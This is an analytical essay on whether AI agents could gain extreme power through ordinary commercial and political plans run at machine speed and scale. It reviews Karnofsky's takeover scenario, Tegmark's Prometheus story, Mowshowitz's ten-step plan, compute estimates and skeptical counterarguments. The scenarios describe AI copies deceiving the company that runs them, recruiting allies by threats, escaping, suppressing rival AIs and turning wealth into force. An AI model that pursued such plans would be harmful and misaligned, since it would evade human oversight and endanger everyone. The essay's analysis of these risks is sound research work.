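# Ordinary human plans executed by AI at superhuman speed, scale and persistence

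## What the claim says

The claim is that AI agents could gain extreme power by doing what ambitious people and organisations already do, such as founding firms, trading, lobbying and buying assets, provided they do it in many copies, at machine speed and without tiring. An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. Some researchers fear that later agents could gain power over the people who run them. The best-known versions of that fear involve inventions no human has made, but this version doesn't depend on such inventions.

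In this claim, an ordinary plan is a course of action that people already use to gain money or influence and that an informed person would recognise. An exotic plan needs technology or methods that no human group has, such as advanced nanotechnology. Extreme power means enough control over resources and institutions that the rest of society can no longer overrule the holder. The richest person alive does not have extreme power, because courts, tax authorities and armies can still overrule him, and neither does a monopoly that a legislature could break up. A copy is one running instance of an AI model, and a developer can run many copies of the same trained model at once.

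Suppose an AI agent founds a firm that keeps the books for small businesses. It uses the fees to hire people for work that requires physical presence, face-to-face contact or a professional licence, and then to buy assets, at first servers and later competitors and office buildings. Once it employs a few thousand people in several districts, it gains political allies through donations, trade associations and the jobs it provides. These are all ordinary business practices. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes where such a plan might lead: AI-led companies outproduce those whose human leaders stay involved, their human employees spend most of the day carrying out the systems' instructions, and people entrust more and more decisions to the systems without scrutiny. The scenario isn't based on data, but its important steps are commercial.

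### Two neighbouring claims

Discussions of AI and power often conflate this claim with the claim that AI will invent decisive new technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of the debate, made the second claim in his answer to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009). He argued that a superintelligence would by definition be much better at inventing than people, so all sorts of theoretically possible technologies could follow quickly. Someone can hold the ordinary-plan claim without taking a position on this, because ordinary plans, such as running a bookkeeping firm, don't require new technology. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it unlikely that machine intelligence will level off near the human level, but they caution that even a far more capable system would not be omnipotent,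 and that nobody can be certain it could reshape matter with nanobots.

The claim that AI will seek power, which philosophers dispute, is also separate. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the leading argument for it, made by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, as a series of premises: (1) capable agents will become feasible to build; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than superficially attractive agents with the wrong ones; (4) some agents with the wrong goals will seek power over humans; (5) the problem will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity; and (6) that disempowerment will be a catastrophe. The argument treats seeking power and succeeding as separate steps, and the ordinary-plan claim concerns success.

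Thorstad's own objection is to the claim that an agent will seek power. He argues that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering everyone else. Money would serve many of his own goals, he observes, but he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it. The objection has force, but mainly against the late steps of an ordinary plan. The early steps require only a wish to be paid, which Thorstad admits to having. Only the late steps, where the firm would have to make itself impossible for anyone to overrule, require the motive he doubts. A human owner could also supply that motive by instruction. The rest of the analysis assumes the motive and examines how far it could be pursued by ordinary means.

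### Speed, scale and persistence

The idea that an agent could be formidable without being cleverer than people goes back to Bostrom's 2014 book, which distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, describes them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when someone adds more of them or organises them better. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all. The ordinary-plan claim relies on speed and numbers and is meant to hold without superhuman quality. Writers on the subject do not always separate quality from the other two. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), for example, credits agents with "speed, scale, and smarts", whereas the ordinary-plan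 claim has persistence in place of smarts.

Speed means faster work per copy. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces Bostrom's example of a simulated brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The thesis estimate is reasonable, since four hours at that rate give 40,000 hours of thought, or about twenty working years. But the world outside does not speed up. In the same passage, such a mind would watch a dropped teacup fall towards the carpet for what would feel like several hours. Similarly, an agent could draft the bookkeeping firm's contracts, prices and tax filings before breakfast, but it would still have to wait for the bank to open.

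Scale means more copies working at once. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates how this differs from speed with the task of quickly finding one fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. More copies help when a task can be divided, but dividing it also requires communication between the parts. Keeping books for five hundred unrelated clients is much easier to divide than deciding whether to buy a rival company.

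Persistence means effort that does not tire or lapse. Bostrom does not treat it as a separate form of superintelligence, though the chapter lists greater reliability and longer life among the advantages of digital hardware. For a business, persistence may matter as much as speed, because the firm's agent chases every unpaid invoice and sends the ninth letter to a planning office with the same care as the first. However, durable hardware does not guarantee that a system will keep to a plan. Whether present systems can do so for months is a question about their time horizon. This is the length of task they complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need.

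The claim leaves out quality of intelligence, but quality is hard to separate fully from speed and scale. Bostrom held that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same even where their direct reach differs. A large, fast population of human-level agents might do the research that leads to a better mind or an exotic technology. The agents' power would then no longer come from ordinary plans alone, even if ordinary plans had produced that mind or technology.

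Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones and that grow as computers improve. They did not pair these advantages with the multipliers below or supply the examples.

| Advantage | What it consists of | Multiplier it feeds | In the bookkeeping firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading and writing at rising bandwidth; today's models take in several books in seconds | Speed | Reads ten years of a client's ledgers while the client is on the phone |
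| Internal processing speed | Reasoning that more computing power makes faster or more parallel | Speed | Compares forty pricing schemes in an hour |
| Working memory and memorisation | Far larger capacity than a human's | Speed, and some quality | Holds a client's whole file in view at once |
| Substrate independence | Moving from one computer to another, possibly while running | Persistence | Carries on elsewhere when a server fails |
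| Lossless replication | Exact copies of code and memory, which an operator can back up, halt and resume | Scale and persistence | Opens five hundred branches, each with the best bookkeeper |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Copies store, replay and learn from one another's records | Scale, and some quality | Learns from one branch's error in all of them |

The table has no row for persistence, but Genewein and colleagues note in the surrounding discussion that an AI can outlast the machine it runs on and that an operator can suspend it for any length of time. They set aside legal and regulatory constraints, and the question of how widely AI will be able to act on the physical world. The table therefore covers what the agents could do with access to a bank or a ministry, but not whether anyone would give them that access.

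They estimate that effective compute (hardware, spending on hardware and algorithmic efficiency multiplied together) grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. For every AI instance that can run today, there could then be more instances than there are people. Even if progress were slower and costs fell fourfold a year, a workload that costs a billion dollars now would cost about a quarter of a million in six years. They add that better models may each need much more computing power, and that competition between rivals may use up the savings. Both cautions apply to the plan, since the firm's competitors can rent copies too.

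### Attempts, success rate, gain

A simple piece of bookkeeping shows where each multiplier acts:

**influence gained in a period = attempts × success rate × gain per success**

In a hypothetical example, a group of people founds 20 firms in a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success is worth $5 million, so the group gains $10 million. If copies of an AI make 2,000 attempts instead and nothing else changes, the gain is $1 billion.

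Speed raises the number of attempts, but by less than the speed-up, because part of each attempt is spent waiting for people, institutions or physical processes. If founding a firm takes 30 weeks of work and 10 weeks of waiting, an agent that works ten times faster needs 13 weeks instead of 40, so it can make about three times as many attempts in the same period. Speed does not change the gain from each success, and it changes the success rate only in contests where the first to arrive wins.

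Scale also increases the number of attempts, with far fewer limits. At best it leaves the other two terms unchanged, and it can lower them. For example, the two-thousandth bookkeeping firm enters a market where the first 1,999 have already driven down fees. Identical copies also share blind spots, so a flaw in the plan makes every branch fail at the same time.

Persistence mainly raises the success rate. It can rescue ventures that would otherwise fail because their founders ran out of patience, but it does not help a firm whose service nobody wants. Over a longer period it also increases the number of attempts, because a founder who never tires will start again after failing.

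Speed, scale and persistence do not directly increase the gain from each success. One success with a decisive weapon might be enough to give someone extreme power, but one successful bookkeeping firm would not be. An ordinary route to extreme power therefore needs either an enormous number of successes or a way to use the gains from one period to make larger attempts in the next.

The identity is true by definition, so it predicts nothing. Money and political standing also have no common unit and can't simply be added together. Ten thousand solvent bookkeeping firms, for example, do not amount to command of an army, and extreme power depends on what everyone else can still do in response.

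### Plans learned from human text

Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, so the plans they produce may resemble human plans. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that this resemblance limits the outcome, at least where extinction is concerned. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and training for good imitation discourages this. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had already formalized part of this argument in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They constructed a cautious imitator that asks its human demonstrator for help when unsure, and proved an upper bound on the likelihood of any event that would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted throughout.

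The fact that people have never done something is weaker evidence than it seems that an AI using human plans couldn't do it, since no human has been able to work as a million copies. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) grants that a perfect imitator can only match its source, but notes that when imitators do beat humans, they typically do so by executing human action sequences faster and more reliably. This is very nearly the ordinary-plan claim, although the paper is about something else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that models imitate almost all written text rather than a single person, so they can plan with broader knowledge than any individual has, and that self-replication alone may take an imitator beyond human capabilities.

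The risk of disaster also grows with the number of plans tried. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers systems that choose at random among the better-scoring outputs from some trusted, normal range. The range must be one that a user can sample many times without ever hitting a bad output. If one human-like plan in a million would end in disaster, a person who tries a few dozen in a lifetime is very unlikely to try a disastrous one, but a million independent tries have a 63% chance of including at least one.

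Current systems also do more than imitate. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes leading language models as reinforcement learners whose training rewards results and penalizes straying from a base model that only predicts. Cohen and colleagues show that when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, this penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. So resemblance to human plans gives some reason to expect each copy to behave ordinarily, but much less reason to expect the copies' combined effect to be ordinary.

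There are three main views on what these plans could add up to. One is that ordinary methods are enough for AI to gain power, because copies of an AI could come to rival humanity in numbers and resources. Another is that however fast the agents think, their pace is set by waiting time and by steps that need someone else's authorisation. A third is that AI gains power chiefly because people hand it over through trade and delegation. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that the more tasks people can delegate to such systems, the stronger their reason to build them.

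## The case that ordinary methods are enough

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known version of the argument from numbers and resources. He meant it to hold even for AI systems no more capable than people. He asked readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation on Earth using only the internet. He thought people would have good reason to fear them, and that a large population of AIs without bodies would be in much the same position.

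### Several hundred million workers

The argument begins with the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. A developer trains a model once, at enormous expense, and can then run each copy cheaply. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which estimates AI's computing needs by comparison with the human brain. He supposed that around 2036 somebody builds a system that can do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second, a tenth of the report's central estimate. Then:

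**10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of work**

So the computing that produced the model could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. This calculation treats computing as a fixed number of operations, but a developer that finished training in 100 days would have hardware able to run over a billion copies at once, so on Karnofsky's assumptions the figure is, if anything, low. However, 10^30 operations would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's annual output, so the argument also depends on computing becoming much cheaper.

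In Karnofsky's scenario, the members of such a population might have the skills of well-paid scientists, software engineers and traders. They spend their earnings on hardware to run more copies, and some of the copies look for ways to fit still more onto the same chips. The population reaches billions, and its "virtual economy" becomes at least as large as the human one.

People could still switch off the servers, so the copies would need property that their opponents cannot easily reach. Karnofsky suggests that they could use promises, deception or threats to recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy land in their own names. The copies might also mislead the company that runs them into believing that a server farm is doing the company's work when it is working for the copies. From a secure base, they would keep earning, recruiting and building until they could overpower everyone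 else. Karnofsky calls these details speculative and says his worry does not depend on any one of them.

He also considers a world where developers deliberately run very few human-level AIs. He thinks that could be worse in one respect, because the first system to escape would have a lot of computing power available to it. It could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, find a few allies and start earning money. This might look to an outsider like a group of people renting servers to trade on financial markets.

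### How many copies could run now

Karnofsky's 300 million was a projection for 2036, and there is now enough information to estimate how many copies an existing company could run. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI, does this for OpenAI and its model GPT-5. The estimate compares the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model produces in a day with the number that a person gets through at work. It rests on these assumptions:

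- **Hardware:** OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and devoted about 44% of them to running models.
- **Use of the hardware:** the chips achieved between 5% and 30% of their rated speed, which gives about 10^25 operations a day.
- **Output:** each token took GPT-5 between 100 billion and 600 billion operations. That implies 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures suggest about 20 trillion, and the combined central estimate is 19 trillion.
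- **A human working day:** somebody who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. On software tasks, however, GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to match a person's day.

The result is about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. That figure already accounts for machines running around the clock, because it compares a full day of machine output with eight hours of human work.

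The hardware figure has since risen. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's hardware at the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, although part of the increase may come from a change of method. OpenAI was using about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI hardware at that time, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The table scales the estimate of 7 million in proportion to the amount of hardware and keeps every other assumption the same.

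| Hardware that runs copies | What changes | Digital workers, central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips for running models, autumn 2025 | Nothing | 7 million |
| The same share of OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | 1.74 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.1 million | 11 million |
| All of OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | OpenAI stops training and experiments | 25 million |
| All working AI chips in the world, end of 2025 | One system runs on everything | 170 to 250 million |

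Only the last row approaches Karnofsky's number, but his date is ten years away and running costs are falling quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If that held for commercial work, a fixed budget would buy about thirteen times as many equally good copies after a year. Some forecasters expect large numbers well before 2036. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid progress, a leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at fifty times human thinking speed by the end of 2027.

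All these counts depend heavily on how much computing power a copy is assumed to need. If a copy needs 10^15 operations per second, a common estimate for the human brain, Epoch AI's 7 million falls to about 100,000. With Karnofsky's figure of 10^14, it would be a little over a million. The range is even wider for future systems. For a training run of the size expected in 2030, *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay, estimates about 8,000 human equivalents if the computing power needed to run a copy rises in step with that used for training, and about 6 billion if it stays flat.

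The argument depends on a very large workforce, but it would still hold if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The meaning of "worker" matters more. In these estimates, a digital worker is an amount of output on tasks that AI can already do. Seven million of them could answer a vast number of customers' letters, but the estimate does not imply that even one could found a company and keep it solvent.

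### The Omega Team

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with the fullest story of a rise by such means. The Omega Team, a group inside a technology company, secretly builds an AI called Prometheus and launches it on a Friday morning. By nightfall Prometheus has redesigned itself several times, and the team puts it to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks such as transcribing recordings. Working under thousands of false names, its software earns more than two dollars for every dollar spent on rented computing. The team reinvests the proceeds and doubles its money every eight hours.

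Within days the doubling stops, because the marketplace has only so many tasks to offer and the team cannot earn more than about a million dollars a day without attracting attention. This is a capacity limit: a strategy's return falls once its own use changes the market. The Omegas get past it by switching to animated films. They reject the stock market because their own products would pay better, and computer games because Prometheus might escape through the code. Their online network takes in $10 million a day within a month and more than $100 million a day after three. Shell companies own the data centres, and the screenwriters and office staff hired as cover have never heard of Prometheus.

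The profits pay for news channels that carry no advertising and deliberately lose money. Rival broadcasters cannot compete with a better-funded free service, and many sell up, often to buyers the Omegas control. Once audiences trust the channels, the team uses them to promote a programme that includes democracy, tax cuts, free trade and lower military spending, most of which weakens national governments. Its companies give to local politicians and rehire people who lost their jobs to automation to work on community projects. This goodwill costs little, since the poorer half of humanity had earned only about 4% of the world's income. Parties that adopt the programme win election after election, and an alliance funded by the companies gradually takes over the work of governments. Coups and uprisings overthrow the few dictators who refuse to be bought.

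People have done most of these things before. They have sold piecework, run studios at a profit and newspapers at a loss, hidden ownership behind shell companies and paid for campaigns. But Tegmark also gives Prometheus two things that belong to an exotic plan, an intelligence far beyond any human's and a stream of inventions, including a wire that superconducts at room temperature. Without them the Omegas would still have a very profitable film studio and a popular news service, but they would lose the technology companies that dominate industry and pay for much of the community work. Prometheus also has no rival, and the people who built it hold the power throughout.

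### Ten steps without inventions

In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, tried to do without the inventions. He imagined a hostile superintelligence loose on the internet, smarter than people, much faster, and able to copy itself. He then ruled out self-improvement, fundamental science and new technology, and required a simple plan that a human could understand. The plan had ten steps:

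1. Obtain resources, above all money.
2. Get people to do what it wants, for pay or for other reasons.
3. Use them to accomplish things in the world.
4. Prevent any other superintelligence from existing.
5. Gather more power.
6. Repeat the earlier steps as often as necessary.
7. Carry on after people notice, since they do not shut down the internet.
8. Put its human allies in control.
9. Automate the infrastructure.
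10. Kill everyone.

Mowshowitz thought such a system would obviously win, and he asked people on Twitter where they disagreed. On the plan as a whole, 34.1% thought the AI was favoured, 49.1% did not, and the rest took neither side. The most common objection was to step 4, which 48.6% thought would probably fail and 43.7% thought would probably succeed. He agreed this was the key step and admitted he had more or less slipped it in.

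The poll can give a rough idea of which steps its respondents found weakest. It can't show how likely the plan is to work or what the public thinks, because the respondents were people who came across Mowshowitz's posts and chose to answer, a sample he himself called unusual and biased. Even the answers about individual steps need care, because he told respondents to assume at each step that the earlier ones had succeeded, and many evidently did not. Roughly the same 30% seem to have rejected every step from the sixth onwards, and about a third still expected people to survive after the system had taken control and automated everything it needed. People who answer this way are rejecting the premise, so the extra doubt about step 4 is more informative than the overall total.

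That doubt is reasonable, because step 4 is unlike the others. Ordinary businesses get money and hire people every day. Preventing every other superintelligence from existing is an outcome, and the plan doesn't specify a familiar way to achieve it. A firm might buy its competitors, tie up the supply of chips or lobby for a favorable licensing law, but it would have to succeed against every rival in every country, including rivals built by governments.

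### Why people have not already done it

Mowshowitz answered the objection that if money, hiring and patience could bring extreme power, some human would have it by now. He argued that people face limits that would not apply to an AI. They die, have a narrow range of skills, can be in only one place at a time, and can attend to only so much. They struggle to coordinate large groups whose members want different things. They also fear retaliation, and most don't want power enough to take the risk. Even so, he pointed out, people fairly often gather enough power to attempt to seize a country, and some succeed.

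Much of this reply is convincing. Persistence deals with the short lifespan, and speed and scale deal with limited attention. Mowshowitz adds that even if copies could not work together, a single very fast one could do the work of hundreds of senior managers at the top of an otherwise human organisation. But he did not think his list fully explained why people leave so many openings unused. One of his readers replied that a model which cannot explain this has a large gap, and that any conclusion drawn from it should allow for that gap. Another suggested that other people get in the way, because a small success attracts little notice but a larger one threatens somebody, who starts to interfere.

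Retaliation is the limit that an AI would find hardest to escape. Mowshowitz believed that an AI with no central core would be practically impossible to shut down, and that people would argue about whether to try while the firms that profited from it defended it. Karnofsky was less confident that AIs could survive a physical attack. He wrote that if their intentions became obvious, people could attack the few places where most of the servers stood, which is why the AIs in his account need a secure base. The distribution of hardware supports him. Epoch AI estimates that a single campus in Indiana, built for the AI company Anthropic, held computing power equal to about two-fifths of everything that Anthropic used at the end of 2025. AI copies that run in buildings of that size depend on sites that people can locate, on external power lines and on the buildings' owners.

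### Finding work for so many

A self-described non-specialist who critiqued Karnofsky's 2036 scenario in the year it was published doubted that anyone could make use of hundreds of millions of new workers within about a year. The critic imagined the manager of a commodity trading firm who suddenly receives a hundred, a thousand or a million extra staff. Somebody has to write their job descriptions, arrange them in a hierarchy, put their work in the right order and keep them from contradicting one another in front of customers and regulators. A million drones watching a city might be fairly easy to direct, but a thousand analysts are much harder, and adding more analysts usually brings less than a proportional gain.

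The critic also doubted that the work would make money quickly enough. A design has to go through physical prototypes, trials and regulatory approval before it can be sold, which takes ten to fifteen years for a new medicine. The first developer of human-level AI might be ahead of its competitors for only six months to two years, and those competitors would be lobbying against it. The developer could borrow against its inventions or sell shares in them, but then it would depend on banks and investors.

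The critic recognised that these objections are weaker for some kinds of work. Scientific research may divide into independent parts that need little management, and much of the trade in software and online services does. More capable copies could supervise the rest. Companies would also have had years to reorganise around less capable systems before 2036. The critic did not think Karnofsky's conclusion needed hundreds of millions of copies, and found an AI takeover plausible with fewer. The objections therefore mainly cast doubt on how quickly the copies could gain power. They would matter most if the first developer's lead was short, because the copies would then have to gain their advantage before others could run their own.

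### Rivals with copies of their own

At the end of 2025 no company had a commanding lead in AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million and Meta's AI laboratory about 1 million, with overlapping margins of error. The leading laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI hardware, which left a great deal for others to rent.

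A reader of *Counting AGIs* argued that this spare capacity favours whichever firm builds human-level AI first. That firm could turn computing directly into revenue, outbid every ordinary customer for more of it, and repeat the process until its copies ran on most of the world's chips. The reader added that if two firms had such AI, they would bid against each other, and the chips would run human-level AI whichever firm won. The reader may be right about the total number of copies, but competition between the firms changes who benefits. They will bid up the price of chips until the chips' owners collect much of the gain. The firms' customers will also gain, through lower fees, and neither firm will necessarily get further ahead.

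For Mowshowitz, one AI system must stop its rivals, because otherwise they can fight back on equal terms. Karnofsky's version doesn't need a single winner, but it does need copies in competing companies to take the same side. He thought a balance between companies would give little protection if the AIs shared goals that humans did not, because the contest would then be between all the companies' AIs together and people, and their relative numbers would matter most.

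Whether AI systems would cooperate with each other is an open question. Karnofsky was unsure, but thought it reasonably likely that systems from similar training would share many of their goals or find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people. Mowshowitz relied on functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every system with the same reasoning. Two exact copies could cooperate on that basis without communicating. The theory gives much less basis for cooperation between systems from different developers, which have different training and instructions. One of Karnofsky's readers suggested that even a small difference in goals might end cooperation among very capable agents. Cooperation is easiest between exact copies of one model, but those copies are only one company's share of all AI systems.

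### From wealth to force

In Karnofsky's version, the AIs use wealth to build military strength. By "defeat" he meant that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Once the copies had a secure base, they would build factories and robots, manufacture weapons or develop new ones, and hack other people's computers until they could disable most of the equipment that might oppose them. Part of this is familiar, because states have long turned economic strength into armies. But companies normally can't do this, and new biological weapons or control over most of the world's computers would go well beyond ordinary methods.

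The base would be most vulnerable while it was arming. Karnofsky expected its formal owners to be human, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognize what it was. He also thought its purpose could stay ambiguous until it had become dangerous to attack, as many fairly small countries are today. Neither point explains how a private owner would assemble heavy weapons without a state's permission. He also mentioned a possible deal in which a government agrees to protect the AIs' territory. The critic of his scenario went further and expected governments to fund human-level AI themselves, for strategic reasons, and to house it in guarded sites with their own power supply. The AIs would then already be in a secure base built by a state and would not have to buy one.

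## The case that waiting and permission set the pace

An AI-run firm can't collect a fee until a client agrees to pay it, or take on licensed work until somebody grants the licence, however many copies of the AI are running. Some researchers conclude from such steps that the outside world would set the pace of an AI's rise. The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they present this as the median outcome.

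### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends largely on separating capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that power must increase with them. Modern humans have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have given them the power to change the planet's climate. AI is one more tool that people can use.

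Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of human control into two steps. AI systems first gain power as their capabilities rise, and that power then leads to the loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think the first step is unavoidable, so they try to ensure that a powerful system would have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather block the first step with methods from existing engineering practice, such as access rights that cover only what a task requires, regular audits, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold.

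An agent at the bookkeeping firm could plan to buy every rival in the county, but it could spend only what the firm's bank allowed. The AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario get around such limits by earning money and recruiting human allies. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much authority people would give the copies, and how quickly, than about what the copies could plan.

### Adoption at human speed

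Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) restated the thesis as a claim about cause and effect. AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a developer builds it, and a long chain of events connects development to deployment. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into a product, individuals learn to use it, and organisations and laws then change around it. Each stage has its own delays, most of which a better model doesn't remove. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

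The guide also distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can give a new capability to hundreds of millions of users overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. In a talk for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* like the essay, Narayanan similarly said that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. All these figures date from 2025 or earlier.

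Most of this evidence concerns existing organisations, which have to retrain staff and rebuild their procedures. A new firm designed around AI agents has no old procedures to replace. In a May 2026 post about the misuse of AI, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves noted that an attacker doesn't have to go through slow organisational adoption. An AI-run company doesn't have to internally either, but it still depends on clients who trust it, bank staff who will hold its money and officials who accept its filings, all of whom work at their usual speed.

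### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an AI could talk anyone into anything, or predict events well enough to skip trial and error. Either ability could shorten many waits. They think machines far outperform people only where human limits matter a great deal, as in chess, which rewards long and fast calculation. Most work isn't like that. Where a job does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest.

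They made two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple software. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think skilled people are already close to the best performance that the randomness of events allows in both areas. The guide adds that this limit can move. For example, better polling makes elections easier to forecast, but human forecasters can use the new polls too.

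The condition about self-interest matters because listeners in most persuasion experiments give up little or nothing by agreeing. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a safety evaluation in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, while others were asked to give up a £20 bonus to charity. A planning officer who signs an unlawful permit risks much more than £20. However, an ordinary plan seldom requires anyone to act against their own interest. A landlord lets an office because the rent is good, and an accountant joins the firm because it pays well. Even if the prediction about persuasion is right, it would mainly restrict the later steps, when the firm would need people to give up their ability to overrule it.

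### Amdahl's law

The effect of waiting on speed has a simple mathematical form. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that they can share, so the rest of the job limits the total gain. The same reasoning applies to any process in which only one part gets faster. For a plan made up of thinking and waiting time, Amdahl's law gives:

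**speed-up = 1 ÷ (waiting share + thinking share ÷ thinking speed)**

Suppose a plan takes a person 100 days, of which 40 are thinking and 60 are waiting for replies, deliveries and approvals.

| Thinking speed | Days of thinking | Days of waiting | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40 | 60 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 times human | 4 | 60 | 64 | 1.56 |
| 100 times human | 0.4 | 60 | 60.4 | 1.66 |
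| 10,000 times human | 0.004 (about six minutes) | 60 | 60.004 | 1.67 |

Speeding up the thinking can never make the plan run more than 1.67 times faster. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed, and the next thousandfold increase saves only four more days.

The limit depends entirely on how much of the plan is waiting. Founding the bookkeeping firm in the earlier example took 30 weeks of work and 10 of waiting, so an agent could do it up to four times faster. A plan with one day of waiting in a hundred could run up to a hundred times faster. The law also treats the amount of waiting as fixed, but better work can reduce it. If the 60 days of waiting consist of three 20-day rounds because the first two applications contained mistakes, an agent that gets the form right the first time waits only 20 days. At ten times human speed, it would finish in 24 days,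 more than four times faster than the person. An agent can also choose plans with short waits.

### A simulated search

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026), a preprint, examines how much an AI would gain from thinking better rather than just faster. It is mainly about exotic plans, in which a superintelligence invents decisive technology within days or weeks. Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, gives the example of drug discovery, where even a brilliant idea for a medicine needs synthesis, toxicity tests and years of clinical trials. Business ideas need tests too, because nobody knows whether clients will pay for a new service until somebody offers it.

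In Luuk's model, an agent searches through a pool of possible improvements, most of which don't work. There are 100 real possibilities, some of which become available only after others have succeeded. In the harder settings there are also nine useless ideas for every real one. At each step the agent picks an idea and spends a fixed amount of time testing it, whether or not it works. The agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the ideas in the pool would work, its chance of picking a working one is:

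**π(β) = β + (1 − β) × r**

The advantage of a more intelligent agent over a less intelligent one is the ratio of their values of π. Luuk gives a "regular" agent an intelligence level, β, of 0.1 and a "superintelligent" agent a β of 0.9. If every idea works, the two agents are equally fast. If one idea in ten works, the superintelligent agent finds the next success 0.91 ÷ 0.19, or about 4.8, times as fast. If one in a hundred works, it does so 8.3 times as fast. As working ideas become rarer, the advantage approaches but never exceeds the ratio of the two intelligence levels, which is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9.

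Luuk then added chokepoints, steps that need someone else's authorisation, such as a licence, a signature or a bank's approval. The simulation placed ten of them at the ideas that unlocked the most other ideas. Getting past a chokepoint took 20 times as long as an ordinary test in the digital setting and five times as long as an ordinary test in the physical setting, where every test was already 100 times slower than a digital one. The table gives the average time each agent took to find all the improvements it could, with one digital test as the unit.

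| Setting | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no chokepoints | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, ten chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no chokepoints | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, ten chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

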